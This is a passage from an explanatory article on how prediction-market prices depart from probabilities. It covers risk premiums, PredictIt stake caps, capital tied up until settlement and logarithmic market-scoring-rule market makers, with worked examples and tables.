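| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
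| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 0.95 | 0.864 | 0.955 |

The range is always about nine points wide, but for likely and unlikely events almost all of it is on the side nearer one half. A contract with a 5% chance can cost 13 cents without attracting sellers, since a No at 87 cents returns only 9%. Scarce capital can therefore preserve a favourite–longshot bias that others have caused. (A long wait for payment also raises the return that traders require.)

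Small mispricings may survive because traders cannot detect them. Medo and colleagues considered a gambler who has to estimate the chance of winning from past results. To profit on average, the gambler needs at least 1,761 past results if the true chance is 51%, and at least 438 if it is 52%.

They also compared an insider, who knows the exact odds of one game each round, with an outsider, who knows only the long-run average but bets on several games. If the average chance of winning is 55%, an outsider betting on four games builds wealth faster than the insider unless the chance of winning the insider's game varies by more than about nine percentage points either side of that average. Money can therefore accumulate with well-diversified traders as well as well-informed ones, which weakens the link between wealth and accuracy.

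All these results require independent events. Fifty contracts on the same party winning different states offer much less diversification than fifty unrelated contracts, so people who trade them remain more cautious.

### Contracts on catastrophes

The effect of marginal utility is largest for global catastrophes, and its direction depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an event with a 10% chance would halve everyone's wealth but leave shops and banks working, a dollar would be worth much more than usual afterwards. With γ = 2, the contract would cost 31 cents. But if money would buy almost nothing afterwards, or few people would be alive to spend it, the payout would be nearly worthless. If a dollar were worth a hundredth of its usual value, the same formula would give a price of about a tenth of a cent. Doubt about whether the exchange would survive to pay would lower the price further.

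Prices on Kalshi move in steps of one cent, so such a contract would trade at a cent or not at all. A higher price would not mean much either. To someone who disregards any outcome in which money is worthless, buying No at 95 cents is a safe investment returning about 5%. If diversified traders require 10%, they will not buy No until Yes costs about nine cents. Enthusiastic buyers of Yes could hold its price anywhere below that, whether the true chance was 0.1% or 50%. The price of a contract on human extinction is therefore almost useless as a probability. For a severe recession or a pandemic that leaves the economy working, the price is still informative but probably too high.

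### How large the premiums are

Stock options provide the clearest evidence of premiums. According to *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026), option prices overstate the probability of a crash, most severely in times of stress. The paper's benchmark conversion assumes an investor with γ = 2 who holds the whole market. It multiplies each state price by the square of the market's value in that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if option prices imply a 10% chance that the market will be worth 0.8 instead of 1, the conversion gives an actual chance of 0.064/0.964, or 6.6%. A different γ would give a different correction.

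*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared the distributions implied by Kalshi prices with the published economic figures. If the prices were true probabilities, a tenth of the figures should fall in each tenth of the implied distribution. Low unemployment and low inflation occurred slightly more often than the prices implied, which suggests that contracts on high unemployment and high inflation were too expensive. The departures were borderline significant for unemployment and headline inflation, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06. They were not significant for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, or for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

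Diercks and colleagues interpret this as some evidence of risk premiums in prices that are otherwise fairly well calibrated. Theory predicts premiums in this direction, since high unemployment and high inflation hurt most households. But the data cover only a few years, and traders who were too pessimistic would have produced the same pattern. The test also does not estimate the size of the premiums.

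There is indirect evidence that some people use these contracts for hedging. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) finds that Kalshi's recession contracts have low daily turnover but many outstanding positions, which suggests that buyers hold them as insurance. However, long-term speculation would produce the same pattern.

Hedging may be more common in markets where institutions dominate. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with options on SOFR, a benchmark overnight lending rate, for the last quarter of 2025. Option prices implied that the Federal Reserve would most likely not cut interest rates, while Kalshi prices and a survey of professionals gave more weight to a cut. Institutions that own bonds may have paid extra for options to insure against rates staying high. But SOFR was also about 0.06 percentage points above the rate the Federal Reserve targets,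 which by itself makes a cut look less likely when judged from option prices.

Elections can also affect everyone's wealth. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* reports that the S&P 500 index of US shares rose 2.5% on the day after Trump's victory in 2024. Suppose the whole rise was due to the result, and share prices had already reflected a 60% chance of it. Shares would then have fallen by about 3.75% if Trump had lost, so people with all their wealth in US shares were about 6.5% richer than they would have been after a loss. If everyone in the market had been in that position and believed Trump had a 60% chance, the Trump contract would have cost 58.5 cents with log utility and 57 cents with γ = 2. Most people have other wealth, such as future earnings, so the actual gap between price and belief was probably smaller.

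Saiegh also derives election odds from S&P 500 options. These odds averaged 55% for Trump over the last month of the campaign, compared with 60% on Polymarket and 56% on Kalshi, and Saiegh concludes that the options gave better forecasts. The method does not justify this conclusion. It treats extra volatility expected around the election as a sign that the challenger will win, and gives odds close to 50% whenever the extra volatility is small. Saiegh also judges the final forecast of 57.7% by how close it came to Trump's 58% share of the electoral votes, but a share of votes is not a probability of winning.

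*Options markets as political forecasts* finds that the odds implied by option prices for the same election closely tracked prediction markets and polls. Option prices also include an adjustment for risk, so their match with prediction markets does not rule out a premium. The match with polls is slightly better evidence that the premium was small.

### Bitcoin contracts compared with options

Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, compared Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin with Binance options that had the same threshold and maturity. The main contract paid out if Bitcoin was above $27,000 at the end of September 2023. Over 214 hourly observations, its price averaged 40.4 cents, while the options implied an average price of 34.8 cents, a gap of 5.6 points. Across three such contracts, the average gap was 6.3 points. The gap was largest when the option-implied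 probability was low and the time to expiry was long, and a typical gap halved in about four hours.

Portnaya offers three explanations:

- **Demand for longshots.** People on Polymarket may overpay for unlikely outcomes, which fits the larger gaps at low probabilities.
- **Slow arbitrage.** Traders may lack the money or the means to trade on both platforms, which fits the four-hour half-life.
- **Different adjustments for risk.** Traders on the two platforms may value a dollar differently in the same outcome.

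These explanations are compatible. Demand for longshots could create a gap, and slow arbitrage could let it persist. Differences in risk adjustment also persist only if something limits arbitrage. Comparing the two markets cannot measure the premium they share. If Bitcoin tends to rise when investors are already well off, both prices will be below the actual probability, and subtracting one from the other removes the effect.

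The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 287 hourly observations come from only three contracts on the same asset, so they provide much less evidence than 287 independent observations would. For one of the three, Polymarket was the cheaper market most of the time. When Portnaya used options from another exchange, Deribit, the gap for the September contract rose from 5.6 to 12.5 points, though over more hours. For four Ethereum contracts, the average gap was only 1.3 points, and three of the four had slightly negative gaps. A simulated strategy that traded on the Bitcoin gaps was profitable after costs, but it made only 16 trades, and its average return was not quite statistically significant.

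People who own Bitcoin could use contracts on its price as insurance, but so far the amounts in published tests are small. Bhaskara and Jerfy (2026), in *Public Opinion as an Option*, simulated an investor with $100,000 in Bitcoin who also bet on Kalshi that it would not reach $100,000. In January 2026, when Bitcoin fell 26%, a fixed hedge of 1,000 contracts reduced the largest drop in the portfolio's value only from 38.5% to 37.9%. Each contract pays at most $1, so the hedge could have paid no more than $1,000, or 1% of the original investment. An active strategy lost 23% instead of 26%, but it traded on estimated mispricings, so it was at least partly speculation.

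## Position limits and money tied up until settlement

In the models so far, only a trader's own money and risk aversion limit the size of a bet. Some exchanges also cap how much each person may stake, and most hold that money until the contract settles.

### Caps on stakes

PredictIt, a US exchange for political contracts, has long capped how much each person can invest in a contract. PredictIt's *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy* explains that the cap is a condition of the exchange's exemption from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Until 2025 the cap was $850, and each contract could have at most 5,000 traders. Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025) reported that a new agreement removed the limit on traders and raised the cap to $3,500. That is the federal limit on an individual's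 campaign contributions, which rises with inflation every two years, according to the CFTC (2025). The Iowa market has a lower cap of $500 per trader.

A position limit stops well-informed traders from outweighing everyone else. Suppose 1,000 casual traders have $100 each, and their estimates of the probability are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten well-informed traders have $50,000 each and all estimate it at 0.7. If everyone is risk-neutral, the price equals the share of the money bet on Yes, as in Manski's model. With only the casual traders, the price would be 50 cents.

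| Cap per trader | Most the ten can bet | Price | Informed traders needed for a price of 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 0.700 | 5 |
| $3,500 | $35,000 | 0.545 | 67 |
| $850 | $8,500 | 0.512 | 275 |

Risk-averse traders behave in much the same way when the cap is small compared with their wealth. If everyone stakes the cap, they all have equal influence on the price, as in Manski's model with equal budgets. The economist David Rothschild similarly said of PredictIt in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) that a very confident person cannot bet enough to correct a biased market, so the price in some markets looks "a little closer to the average trader than the marginal trader".

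The cap restrains rich people just as effectively when they are wrong. If the true probability in the example were 0.5, a cap of $850 would reduce the error from 20 points to about one. PredictIt's general counsel argued in a press release that the new cap prevents "billionaires from distorting the odds" (PredictIt, 2025). A cap's effect on accuracy depends on whether the people with the most money to bet are also the best informed.

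A cap also reduces the reward for becoming well informed. Someone who discovers that a 50-cent contract is worth 55 cents can expect to make at most $85 from an $850 stake. That would not pay for a private poll like the one the French trader commissioned in 2024. With a cap this low, a person could know better than the market for years without getting rich, contrary to a common argument that *Limits of current US prediction markets (PredictIt case study)* discusses.

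### What PredictIt's record shows

Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt, which capped positions, with uncapped markets over the last month before the 2024 presidential election. PredictIt's Brier score was 0.219, worse than any uncapped market's (0.185 at most) but better than any poll-based model's (0.241 at least). Its price for Trump averaged 53%, about four to seven points lower than on the uncapped markets. Crane and Strumpf attribute PredictIt's worse score to the cap, which they think kept profit-motivated traders from setting the price.

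As in the earlier comparison of markets and models, the ranking depends on Trump's win. If he had lost, PredictIt would have beaten every uncapped market. In the few other contests that both exchanges listed, PredictIt did only slightly worse than Kalshi. It scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 for the presidential races in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 for two Senate races.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the cap, because PredictIt charges higher fees, is smaller and has different users. Kalshi, which competes with PredictIt and benefits from the conclusion, supplied the trade records for much of the paper. PredictIt's operator supplied data too, and anyone can check the accuracy scores against published prices.

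Clinton and Huang reached the opposite ranking for the same election. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* cites these figures as a reason for caution about these markets. However, the exchanges listed different contracts, and an exchange with more hard questions will do worse on this measure. Neither study isolates the effect of the cap on PredictIt's accuracy. Zitzewitz (2026), in *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, treats PredictIt as a case of limits to arbitrage, the obstacles that keep traders from profiting from a mispricing and thereby correcting it.

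Records of individual traders give better evidence of how a cap might work. Crane and Strumpf had the party registration of some traders in PredictIt's 2016 presidential market. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%. On Kalshi in 2024, however, they found no significant partisan gap among people with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume.

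The two measures differ because Kalshi's records do not include party registration, so the paper inferred traders' politics from how their neighbourhoods voted. In neighbourhoods where one party won more than 75% of the vote, the partisan gap among Kalshi users with ten or fewer trades was 31 to 37 points. Kalshi's casual bettors may therefore have been at least as partisan as PredictIt's traders. But Kalshi also had very active traders with enough money to outweigh the casual bettors, which an $850 cap would have prevented.

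The PredictIt sample is small, though. Only 239 of its 962 traders were registered with a major party, and 61 of those were Republicans. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump contracts than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as hedging against a Trump victory, so even a strong link between traders' politics and their trades might not mean that they bet on the candidate they like.

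### Why a delayed dollar costs less

Even without a position limit, traders may leave an error alone because correcting it ties up their money. Prediction markets usually require full collateral, which means traders must deposit enough in advance to cover their largest possible loss. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules* describes full collateral as a condition of the relief the CFTC gave to several US platforms.

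Suppose a contract has probability p of paying $1 in T years, and a trader could safely earn a return of r per year elsewhere. Spending π on the contract means giving up π(1 + r)^T at the end. Ignoring risk, the contract is worth buying only if p is at least that large, so the most the trader would pay is

π = p/(1 + r)^T.

If a contract has a 99% chance of paying $1 in one year and a trader could earn 5% elsewhere, the most the trader would pay for it is 0.99/1.05, or 94.3 cents. The trader would find 95 cents too high, even though they are almost certain the event will happen.

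The price can still differ from 94.3 cents. The same trader would pay at most 0.01/1.05, or just under one cent, for No. Since Yes and No together cost $1, the trader buys No only if Yes costs more than 99.0 cents. Between 94.3 and 99.0 cents, the trader does nothing. Scarce capital produced the same kind of limits in the previous section, but here the gap between them grows with the time until settlement.

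| Probability | Prices ignored, one month to settlement | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 to 0.054 | 0.048 to 0.095 | 0.041 to 0.218 |
| 0.50 | 0.498 to 0.502 | 0.476 to 0.524 | 0.411 to 0.589 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 to 0.990 | 0.943 to 0.990 | 0.814 to 0.992 |

A few enthusiastic buyers can therefore keep a long shot's price high for years. For an event with a 50% chance, the delay before settlement makes both sides equally unattractive, so it does not push the price up or down.

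Traders gain especially little from correcting small pricing errors in markets that settle far in the future. Suppose a contract that settles in four years costs 60 cents, and a trader is sure that its true probability is 63%. The expected return over the four years is 5%, or about 1.2% a year, while the same money would earn 21.6% elsewhere over that period. Buying the contract and holding it to settlement makes sense only if the trader believes the probability is above 72.9%. The trader could sell sooner if the price rose to 63 cents, but that requires someone else to correct the error first.

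The same problem can keep prices different across exchanges. A trader who buys Yes on one exchange and No on another will collect $1 whatever the outcome, but neither exchange counts the other position as security. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* lists the interest lost on both deposits among the costs of such trades between Intrade and Betfair, along with the risk that one exchange might close, as Intrade later did.

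The interest lost while money is tied up cannot explain every price gap. At average prices in the last month of the 2024 campaign, betting on Trump on Kalshi and against him on Polymarket would have returned about 2.5% within a month. A month's interest at 5% a year is only about 0.4%. Fees, doubts about payment or the difficulty of using both exchanges must account for most of that gap.

### Discounts on near-certain contracts

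If waiting for settlement lowers prices, the effect should be clearest in contracts whose outcome nobody seriously doubts. Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months a No share cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that a buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money in the contract for most of the year.

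Gebele and Matthes trace this line of research to Page and Clemen (2013), who studied Intrade contracts and found that calibration depended on the time left until expiry. Page and Clemen also considered opportunity costs and the price ranges in which people prefer not to trade. According to Gebele and Matthes, the Intrade data made it hard to separate the cost of waiting from uncertainty about the event itself.

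Gebele and Matthes tried to separate them using Polymarket data up to the end of 2025. They selected contracts with one side priced at 90 cents or more for at least seven days in a row. For each length of time before settlement, they took the highest prices, assuming these belonged to the events with the least doubt, and calculated the annual return from buying at those prices and waiting for the $1 payout.

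This implied return was always positive. It fell steeply as time to settlement increased to roughly 20 days, levelled off, and later rose to a hump at around 230 to 260 days. The high returns close to settlement have little economic importance. Someone who buys a contract at 99.9 cents after the result is known, and waits two hours for payment, earns an annualized return of more than 400% on paper. The most successful such trader in the data made about $23,600 from 35,000 trades, with a median profit of four cents.

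Gebele and Matthes tested whether the discount over longer waits could explain why near-certain contracts looked too cheap. In their sample, the gap between how often these contracts paid out and their price grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. They then divided each price by a discount estimated from the highest prices, using three definitions of "highest".

| Prices used to estimate the discount | Average implied return per year | Reduction in the effect of time |
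|---|---|---|
| The single highest | 3.1% | 48% |
| 0.1 percentile from the top | 4.4% | 60% |
| 0.5 percentile from the top | 6.9% | 88% |

Gebele and Matthes got similar results when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others. Still, the 88% figure probably overstates how much of the effect their explanation accounts for. Moving further below the highest prices adds contracts that traders had some reason to doubt, and a larger discount removes more of the effect whatever caused it. They accept that remaining doubt biases their estimated returns upwards.

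A more serious problem is that Gebele and Matthes excluded markets in which the price later reversed sharply, which removes many of the favourites that lost. The remaining favourites would pay out more often than their prices implied even if money were never tied up. Contracts further from settlement have more time to reverse, so this exclusion could itself produce part of the effect of time to settlement.

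The correction also does little to improve overall accuracy. It reduced calibration error by about 1% for contracts within 30 days of settlement and by 20% for those more than 180 days away, but Brier scores improved by less than 1% at every horizon. Most of a typical forecast's squared error comes from not knowing what will happen, and adjusting for interest doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Interest and shared collateral

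The simplest remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. If the exchange pays 4% a year on the value of a position and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, the trader gives up only about 1% a year by waiting. The one-year contract with a 99% chance of paying is then worth 98.0 cents, instead of the 94.3 cents it is worth without interest.

Kalshi pays a variable rate on collateral, while Polymarket pays 4% on positions in selected long-running markets. Gebele and Matthes found that Kalshi's near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 than Polymarket's at most horizons, and that their prices depended less on the time to settlement. This is what interest should do, but the exchanges also differ in their fees, users and contracts. (*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests the remedy with AI traders.)

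Paying interest on only some contracts may make the others less attractive. A trader who holds both Yes and No in a rewarded Polymarket contract earns 4% without taking a position on the event, so they have little reason to accept 3% on a near-certain contract that earns no reward. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but do not yet see clear evidence of it.

The other remedy is to require less money. When exactly one candidate will win, bets against different candidates cannot all lose. In 2016, PredictIt required traders to post only their worst-case loss across such linked contracts (Sethi, 2016). In April of that year, one No contract on each of the three listed outcomes of the presidential election cost $1.96 in total. Two of the three were certain to pay, for a guaranteed $2.00, so without fees this bundle would have required no money.

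The opportunity remained because fees could wipe out the profit. For example, if the exchange took 10% of the profit on each winning contract, and the losing No had cost 40 cents, the fees would be 4.4 cents and the gain before fees only 4 cents. The cap of $850 in each contract also made the trade hardly worth the trouble, since nobody could have made more than about $52 from it, even before fees. Sethi noted that such prices would never appear on the Iowa market. Iowa's cap was even tighter, so fees are probably the main explanation.

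In some Polymarket events with several outcomes, traders can get money back before settlement by converting their contracts, a design Polymarket calls negRisk. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win. A No on A plus a No on B pays $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes on C. A trader can exchange the two No contracts for that combination and use the dollar immediately. With more outcomes, one conversion can free more money. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in these events than in ordinary ones, especially when the event had six to eight outcomes.

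Conversion mostly corrects the prices of long shots. Suppose an eight-candidate race settles in a year, one candidate is nearly certain to win, and traders require a 5% return. A Yes on the favourite is then worth about 95.2 cents. Without conversion, each of the other seven could cost as much as 4.8 cents before traders would bet against it, and the eight prices could add up to $1.29. With free conversion the prices must add up to $1, so the seven long shots cost about 4.8 cents in total, or 0.7 cents each. The favourite still costs 95.2 cents, and its price would rise only if the market paid interest or settled sooner.

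## Prices set by automated market makers

On an exchange, a trade needs two people who want opposite sides at the same time, so a question that interests few people may have no useful price. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives an example from the exchange Intrade in January 2012. The best bid and offer were 53.3 and 53.9 cents on Barack Obama's re-election, but 15.1 and 99.0 cents on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney.

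An automated market maker always offers to trade, so traders do not need to find someone to take the other side. Its operator covers any losses. But its formula and opening price affect the market price, along with traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), Devanur, Dudík and colleagues call it a de facto industry standard and list Microsoft and Yahoo among the companies that have used it.

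Suppose the market maker has sold xᵢ contracts on each outcome i. It keeps track of a cost function,

C = b ln(Σ exp(xᵢ/b)),

where b is a positive number that the operator chooses. Each trader pays the amount by which their trade raises C. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

πᵢ = exp(xᵢ/b) / Σ exp(xⱼ/b),

so the prices always add up to $1. With two outcomes, each Yes contract sold raises the log-odds of the Yes price by 1/b. If b is 100 and Yes costs 50 cents, ten Yes contracts cost $5.12 and raise the price to 52.5 cents. If b is 10, they cost $6.20 and raise it to 73.1 cents.

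By these formulas, a trader who moves the price from π to π′ makes b ln(π′/π) if the event happens and b ln((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) if it does not. One amount is a gain and the other a loss. Each is the difference between two logarithmic scores, which is why *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes the market as a sequential scoring rule. In effect, the operator pays each trader for improving on the previous price.

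*LOPMM* (2026) shows that, over a series of trades, these payments add up to a total loss for the operator of b ln(closing price/opening price) for the outcome that occurs, regardless of the trades in between. A closing price cannot exceed $1, so the loss cannot exceed b ln(1/opening price). For a two-outcome market that opens at 50 cents, the limit is b ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100.

When such a market closes at 90 cents, the operator loses $58.78 if the event happens and gains $160.94 if it does not. If 90% is the correct probability, the operator loses $36.81 on average in exchange for a better forecast.

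A higher b lets people trade more without moving the price much, but it exposes the operator to larger losses. Other formulas have the same trade-off. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) shows that if two market makers have the same worst-case loss, one can be more liquid than the other at some prices but not at all of them.

### How far one trader moves the price

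Consider a trader with belief q who does not plan to trade again. Moving the price from π to π′ gives an expected profit of

b[q ln(π′/π) + (1 − q) ln((1 − π′)/(1 − π))],

which is highest when π′ = q. A risk-neutral trader with enough money therefore moves the price exactly to their belief. Unlike Manski's price takers, the trader stops there, because each purchase makes the next one dearer.

Reaching the belief can be expensive. If b is 100 and the price is 50 cents, a trader who believes 0.9 has to spend $160.94. If the trader has only $10, they stop when their possible loss reaches $10:

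−100 ln((1 − π′)/0.5) = 10, so π′ = 1 − 0.5e^(−0.1) = 0.548.

Anyone with $10 and a belief above 0.548 makes the same trade. As in Manski's model, limited budgets also give buyers of the cheaper side more influence. When Yes costs 90 cents, spending $10 on Yes raises its price by one point, while spending $10 on No lowers it by 8.6 points.

A risk-averse trader may stop early even with plenty of money. In the earlier state-price formula, the ratio of a dollar's value in the two outcomes is e^(−ax) for a CARA trader who has bought x contracts and has no other stake in the event. The trader therefore stops when

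ln(π′/(1 − π′)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ax.

Buying x contracts also raises the market's log-odds by x/b:

ln(π′/(1 − π′)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + x/b.

Let g be the initial gap between the trader's log-odds and the market's. Combining the two equations gives g = x(a + 1/b), so the market's log-odds rise by

x/b = g/(1 + ab).

The trader closes a fraction 1/(1 + ab) of the gap. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) proves this for a broad class of contracts, with b set to 1.

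The table shows what different traders who believe 0.9 would do when b is 100 and the price is 50 cents.

| Trader | Contracts bought | Cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, ample money | 219.7 | $160.94 | 0.900 |
| Risk-neutral, $10 | 19.1 | $10.00 | 0.548 |
| Log utility, $100 | 97.0 | $59.81 | 0.725 |
| CARA, a = 0.01 per dollar | 109.9 | $69.31 | 0.750 |
| CARA, a = 0.1 per dollar | 20.0 | $10.49 | 0.550 |

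The $10 trader and the more risk-averse CARA trader move the price to almost the same level, so an observer could not tell from the price whether a trader had a small budget or was risk averse. If both traders' belief were 0.6 instead, the $10 trader would make the same trade, but the CARA trader would raise the price only to 0.509.

### Where repeated trading leads

When traders are risk-neutral and have ample money, the price equals the belief of whoever traded last. If the earlier optimist, who puts the probability at 0.9, and the sceptic, who puts it at 0.5, take turns trading, the price swings between 90 and 50 cents. Abernethy and colleagues conclude that such a market does not meaningfully combine beliefs.

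Suppose each trader has a private sample of the same size and treats the current price as a summary of the earlier samples. Abernethy and colleagues show that the price then becomes a simple average of the traders' sample estimates and the opening price. To weigh the price correctly, each trader needs to know how many people have already traded, so the researchers recommend displaying that number.

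CARA traders combine their beliefs without any such learning. If each trades only once, recent traders count most. When ab is 1, the latest trader's log-odds have a weight of one half, the previous trader's a quarter, and so on. If the traders keep coming back, the order stops mattering. Trading ends when every trader's stopping condition holds at the same price, and adding up their positions gives

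log-odds of price = (b × opening log-odds + Σ(trader's log-odds/aᵢ)) / (b + Σ(1/aᵢ)).

Yu and colleagues prove that the price converges to this value, which is a weighted version of the earlier geometric mean of beliefs. The market maker counts as one more CARA trader, with a risk aversion of 1/b and a belief equal to the opening price. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic both have a = 0.01, b is 100 and the market opens at 50 cents. All three have equal weight, and the price settles at 67.5 cents. If the two traded only with each other, the price would be 75 cents.

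For CRRA traders, the final price also depends on their wealth and the order in which they trade. Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, prove that the price converges when risk-averse traders with limited budgets return repeatedly. In one of their examples, two traders each have $10 and γ = 2. One believes the probability is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.9. If b = 10 and the opening price is 60 cents, the price settles at 59 cents when the pessimist trades first and 58 cents when the optimist trades first.

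The order of trades matters here because it changes how much the traders pay. If the optimist trades first and pushes the price up, the pessimist can sell at higher prices and ends up richer, whatever the outcome, than if they had traded first. This extra wealth affects a CRRA trader's later bets but not a CARA trader's.

Sethi and Vaughan suggest a rule of thumb that estimates the final price as a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the opening price. Each belief is weighted by the trader's budget, and the opening price by the operator's worst-case loss. In the example just given, the rule predicts 56.6 cents, which is about two cents too low. If the optimist and the sceptic have log utility and $100 each, with b at 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, the rule predicts 64.9 cents, and the actual price settles at about 63.7 cents. On an exchange, the price would be exactly 70 cents.

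Yu and colleagues offer a different approximation, which takes account of γ. When the market maker is small compared with the traders, each outcome's price is roughly proportional to

(Σ wⱼqⱼ^(1/γ))^γ,

where wⱼ is a trader's wealth and qⱼ is that trader's belief about the outcome. At γ = 1 this is the wealth-weighted mean. For the optimist and the sceptic, it gives 66.9 cents at γ = ½ and 72.4 cents at γ = 2, while the exact market-clearing prices are 65.9 and 72.4 cents. In simulations with 50 traders, the full version of this approximation was much more accurate than a wealth-weighted mean when γ was far from 1.

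They also find that the order in which traders arrive can matter more when traders are less risk-averse. In a three-outcome market with two traders whose wealth was 8 and 12, switching the order changed one price by 0.04 points at γ = 0.5 but by 3.5 points at γ = 0.3. In their model, the market maker also has CRRA utility. They prove that the effect of order disappears as the number of traders grows, if traders arrive at random and their beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution.

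### Many small budgets or one large one

Budgets limit how far traders can move the price, so the price could depend on whether the same amount of money belongs to one trader or many. Devanur and colleagues call a market "budget additive" if two traders with the same belief move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget.

In an LMSR market with two outcomes, each dollar spent on Yes multiplies the price of No by e^(−1/b), no matter who spends it. With b at 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, ten traders who each spend $10 on Yes raise its price to 81.6 cents, as would one trader who spends $100. Sixteen traders spending $10 each would raise it to 89.9 cents, close to a shared belief of 0.9.

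Devanur and colleagues prove that the LMSR is budget additive with any number of outcomes. A collection of separate questions is also budget additive if each has its own LMSR. A cap on individual stakes therefore does no harm in such a market if enough people share the well-informed view. This result assumes that traders are risk neutral and that each acts as if nobody will trade after them.

The property can fail for other formulas when contracts pay varying amounts. In a counterexample with a quadratic cost function, a single trader with $1.215 can move the prices to their belief. Three traders who share that belief and have the same total budget, split into $0.09, $0.56 and $0.565, do not move the prices that far.

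### When a price moves away from a trader's belief

With two outcomes, a trader on a small budget still moves the price towards their beliefs. Fortnow and Sami prove that with three or more outcomes, no smooth scoring rule of the usual kind guarantees that such a trader moves the prices in a straight line towards their beliefs.

Under the LMSR, a trader with a limited budget can push a price away from their own estimate. Suppose three candidates each cost 33.3 cents and b is 100. A trader with $10 gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The first two look underpriced, but the first offers an expected return of 80% and the second only 5%, so the trader spends all $10 on the first. This raises the first candidate's price to 39.7 cents. Because prices must add up to $1, the other two fall to 30.2 cents each, even though the trader thought the second was already too low.

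A larger budget at first moves the second candidate's price further from the trader's belief. With about $21, the trader would push that price down to 27 cents. They would need about $125 to bring it back to 33.3 cents, and $190 to bring all three prices to their beliefs. Because the LMSR is budget additive, a crowd of small traders with the same beliefs would have the same effect as one trader with their combined budget.

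Fortnow and Sami also prove that a range of beliefs can lead to the same trade. In this example, someone with $10 and beliefs of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would make the same trade, although they think the second candidate is overpriced. Other traders could not work out which beliefs led to the trade even if they knew the budget.

Fortnow and Sami extend their result from races with several candidates to two independent yes-or-no events, such as a hurricane striking a city this year and one striking it next year. To fix the problem, they propose a mechanism in which traders deposit their budgets and report their beliefs. Prices then move in a straight line towards those beliefs, and each trader does best by reporting honestly.

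### Three sources of error and the choice of b

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, divide the difference between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

- **Sampling error** is the true probability minus the price at which the traders would clear the market among themselves.
- **Market-maker bias** is that clearing price minus the price at which trading with the market maker would settle.
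- **Convergence error** is the settled price minus the current one.

The choice of b affects only the bias and the convergence error. For CARA traders, Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is roughly proportional to b when b is small. But a smaller b slows convergence, because traders exchange fewer contracts on each visit.

The table shows this trade-off for the optimist and the sceptic with a = 0.01. The market opens at 50 cents, and the two take turns trading, starting with the optimist. Without a market maker, their clearing price would be 75 cents.

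| b | Most the operator can lose | Settled price | Trades until the price stays within one point of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | 0.740 | 32 |
| 100 | $69.31 | 0.675 | 5 |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | 0.546 | 1 |

When b is 10, the optimist's first trade raises the price to 88 cents, the sceptic's first trade lowers it to 55, and the swings shrink by only about a tenth with each trade. An early price therefore depends heavily on who traded last. When b is 1,000, the price is steady from the start but stays close to the operator's starting price.

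Dudík and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated ten traders in a market with five outcomes. A large b gave the lowest error if the market ran only briefly, but a small b did better after many trades. To keep the bias constant, they recommend setting b in proportion to the sum of 1/aᵢ over all traders, which measures how much money the traders are willing to commit. An operator who expects twice as many similar traders can therefore double b.

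This advice is hard to follow because an operator rarely knows in advance who will trade or how cautious they will be. Devanur and colleagues describe setting b as "more (black) art than science". *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) explores market makers that instead adjust their liquidity during trading.

An operator could also run a separate yes-or-no market for each outcome. Dudík and colleagues compared such markets with a single LMSR at the same bias. The number of trades needed for a given accuracy differed by at most a factor of two, but the operator could lose more with separate markets. With ten outcomes, the worst-case loss is 2.3b for the single LMSR and at least 3.5b for the separate markets.

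Sampling error falls as the number of traders grows, but only if the traders' errors are independent and centred on the truth. Dudík and colleagues leave out shared errors, such as those of traders who all rely on the same misleading poll. Adding traders or choosing a better b would not correct these errors.

### Trading without disagreement

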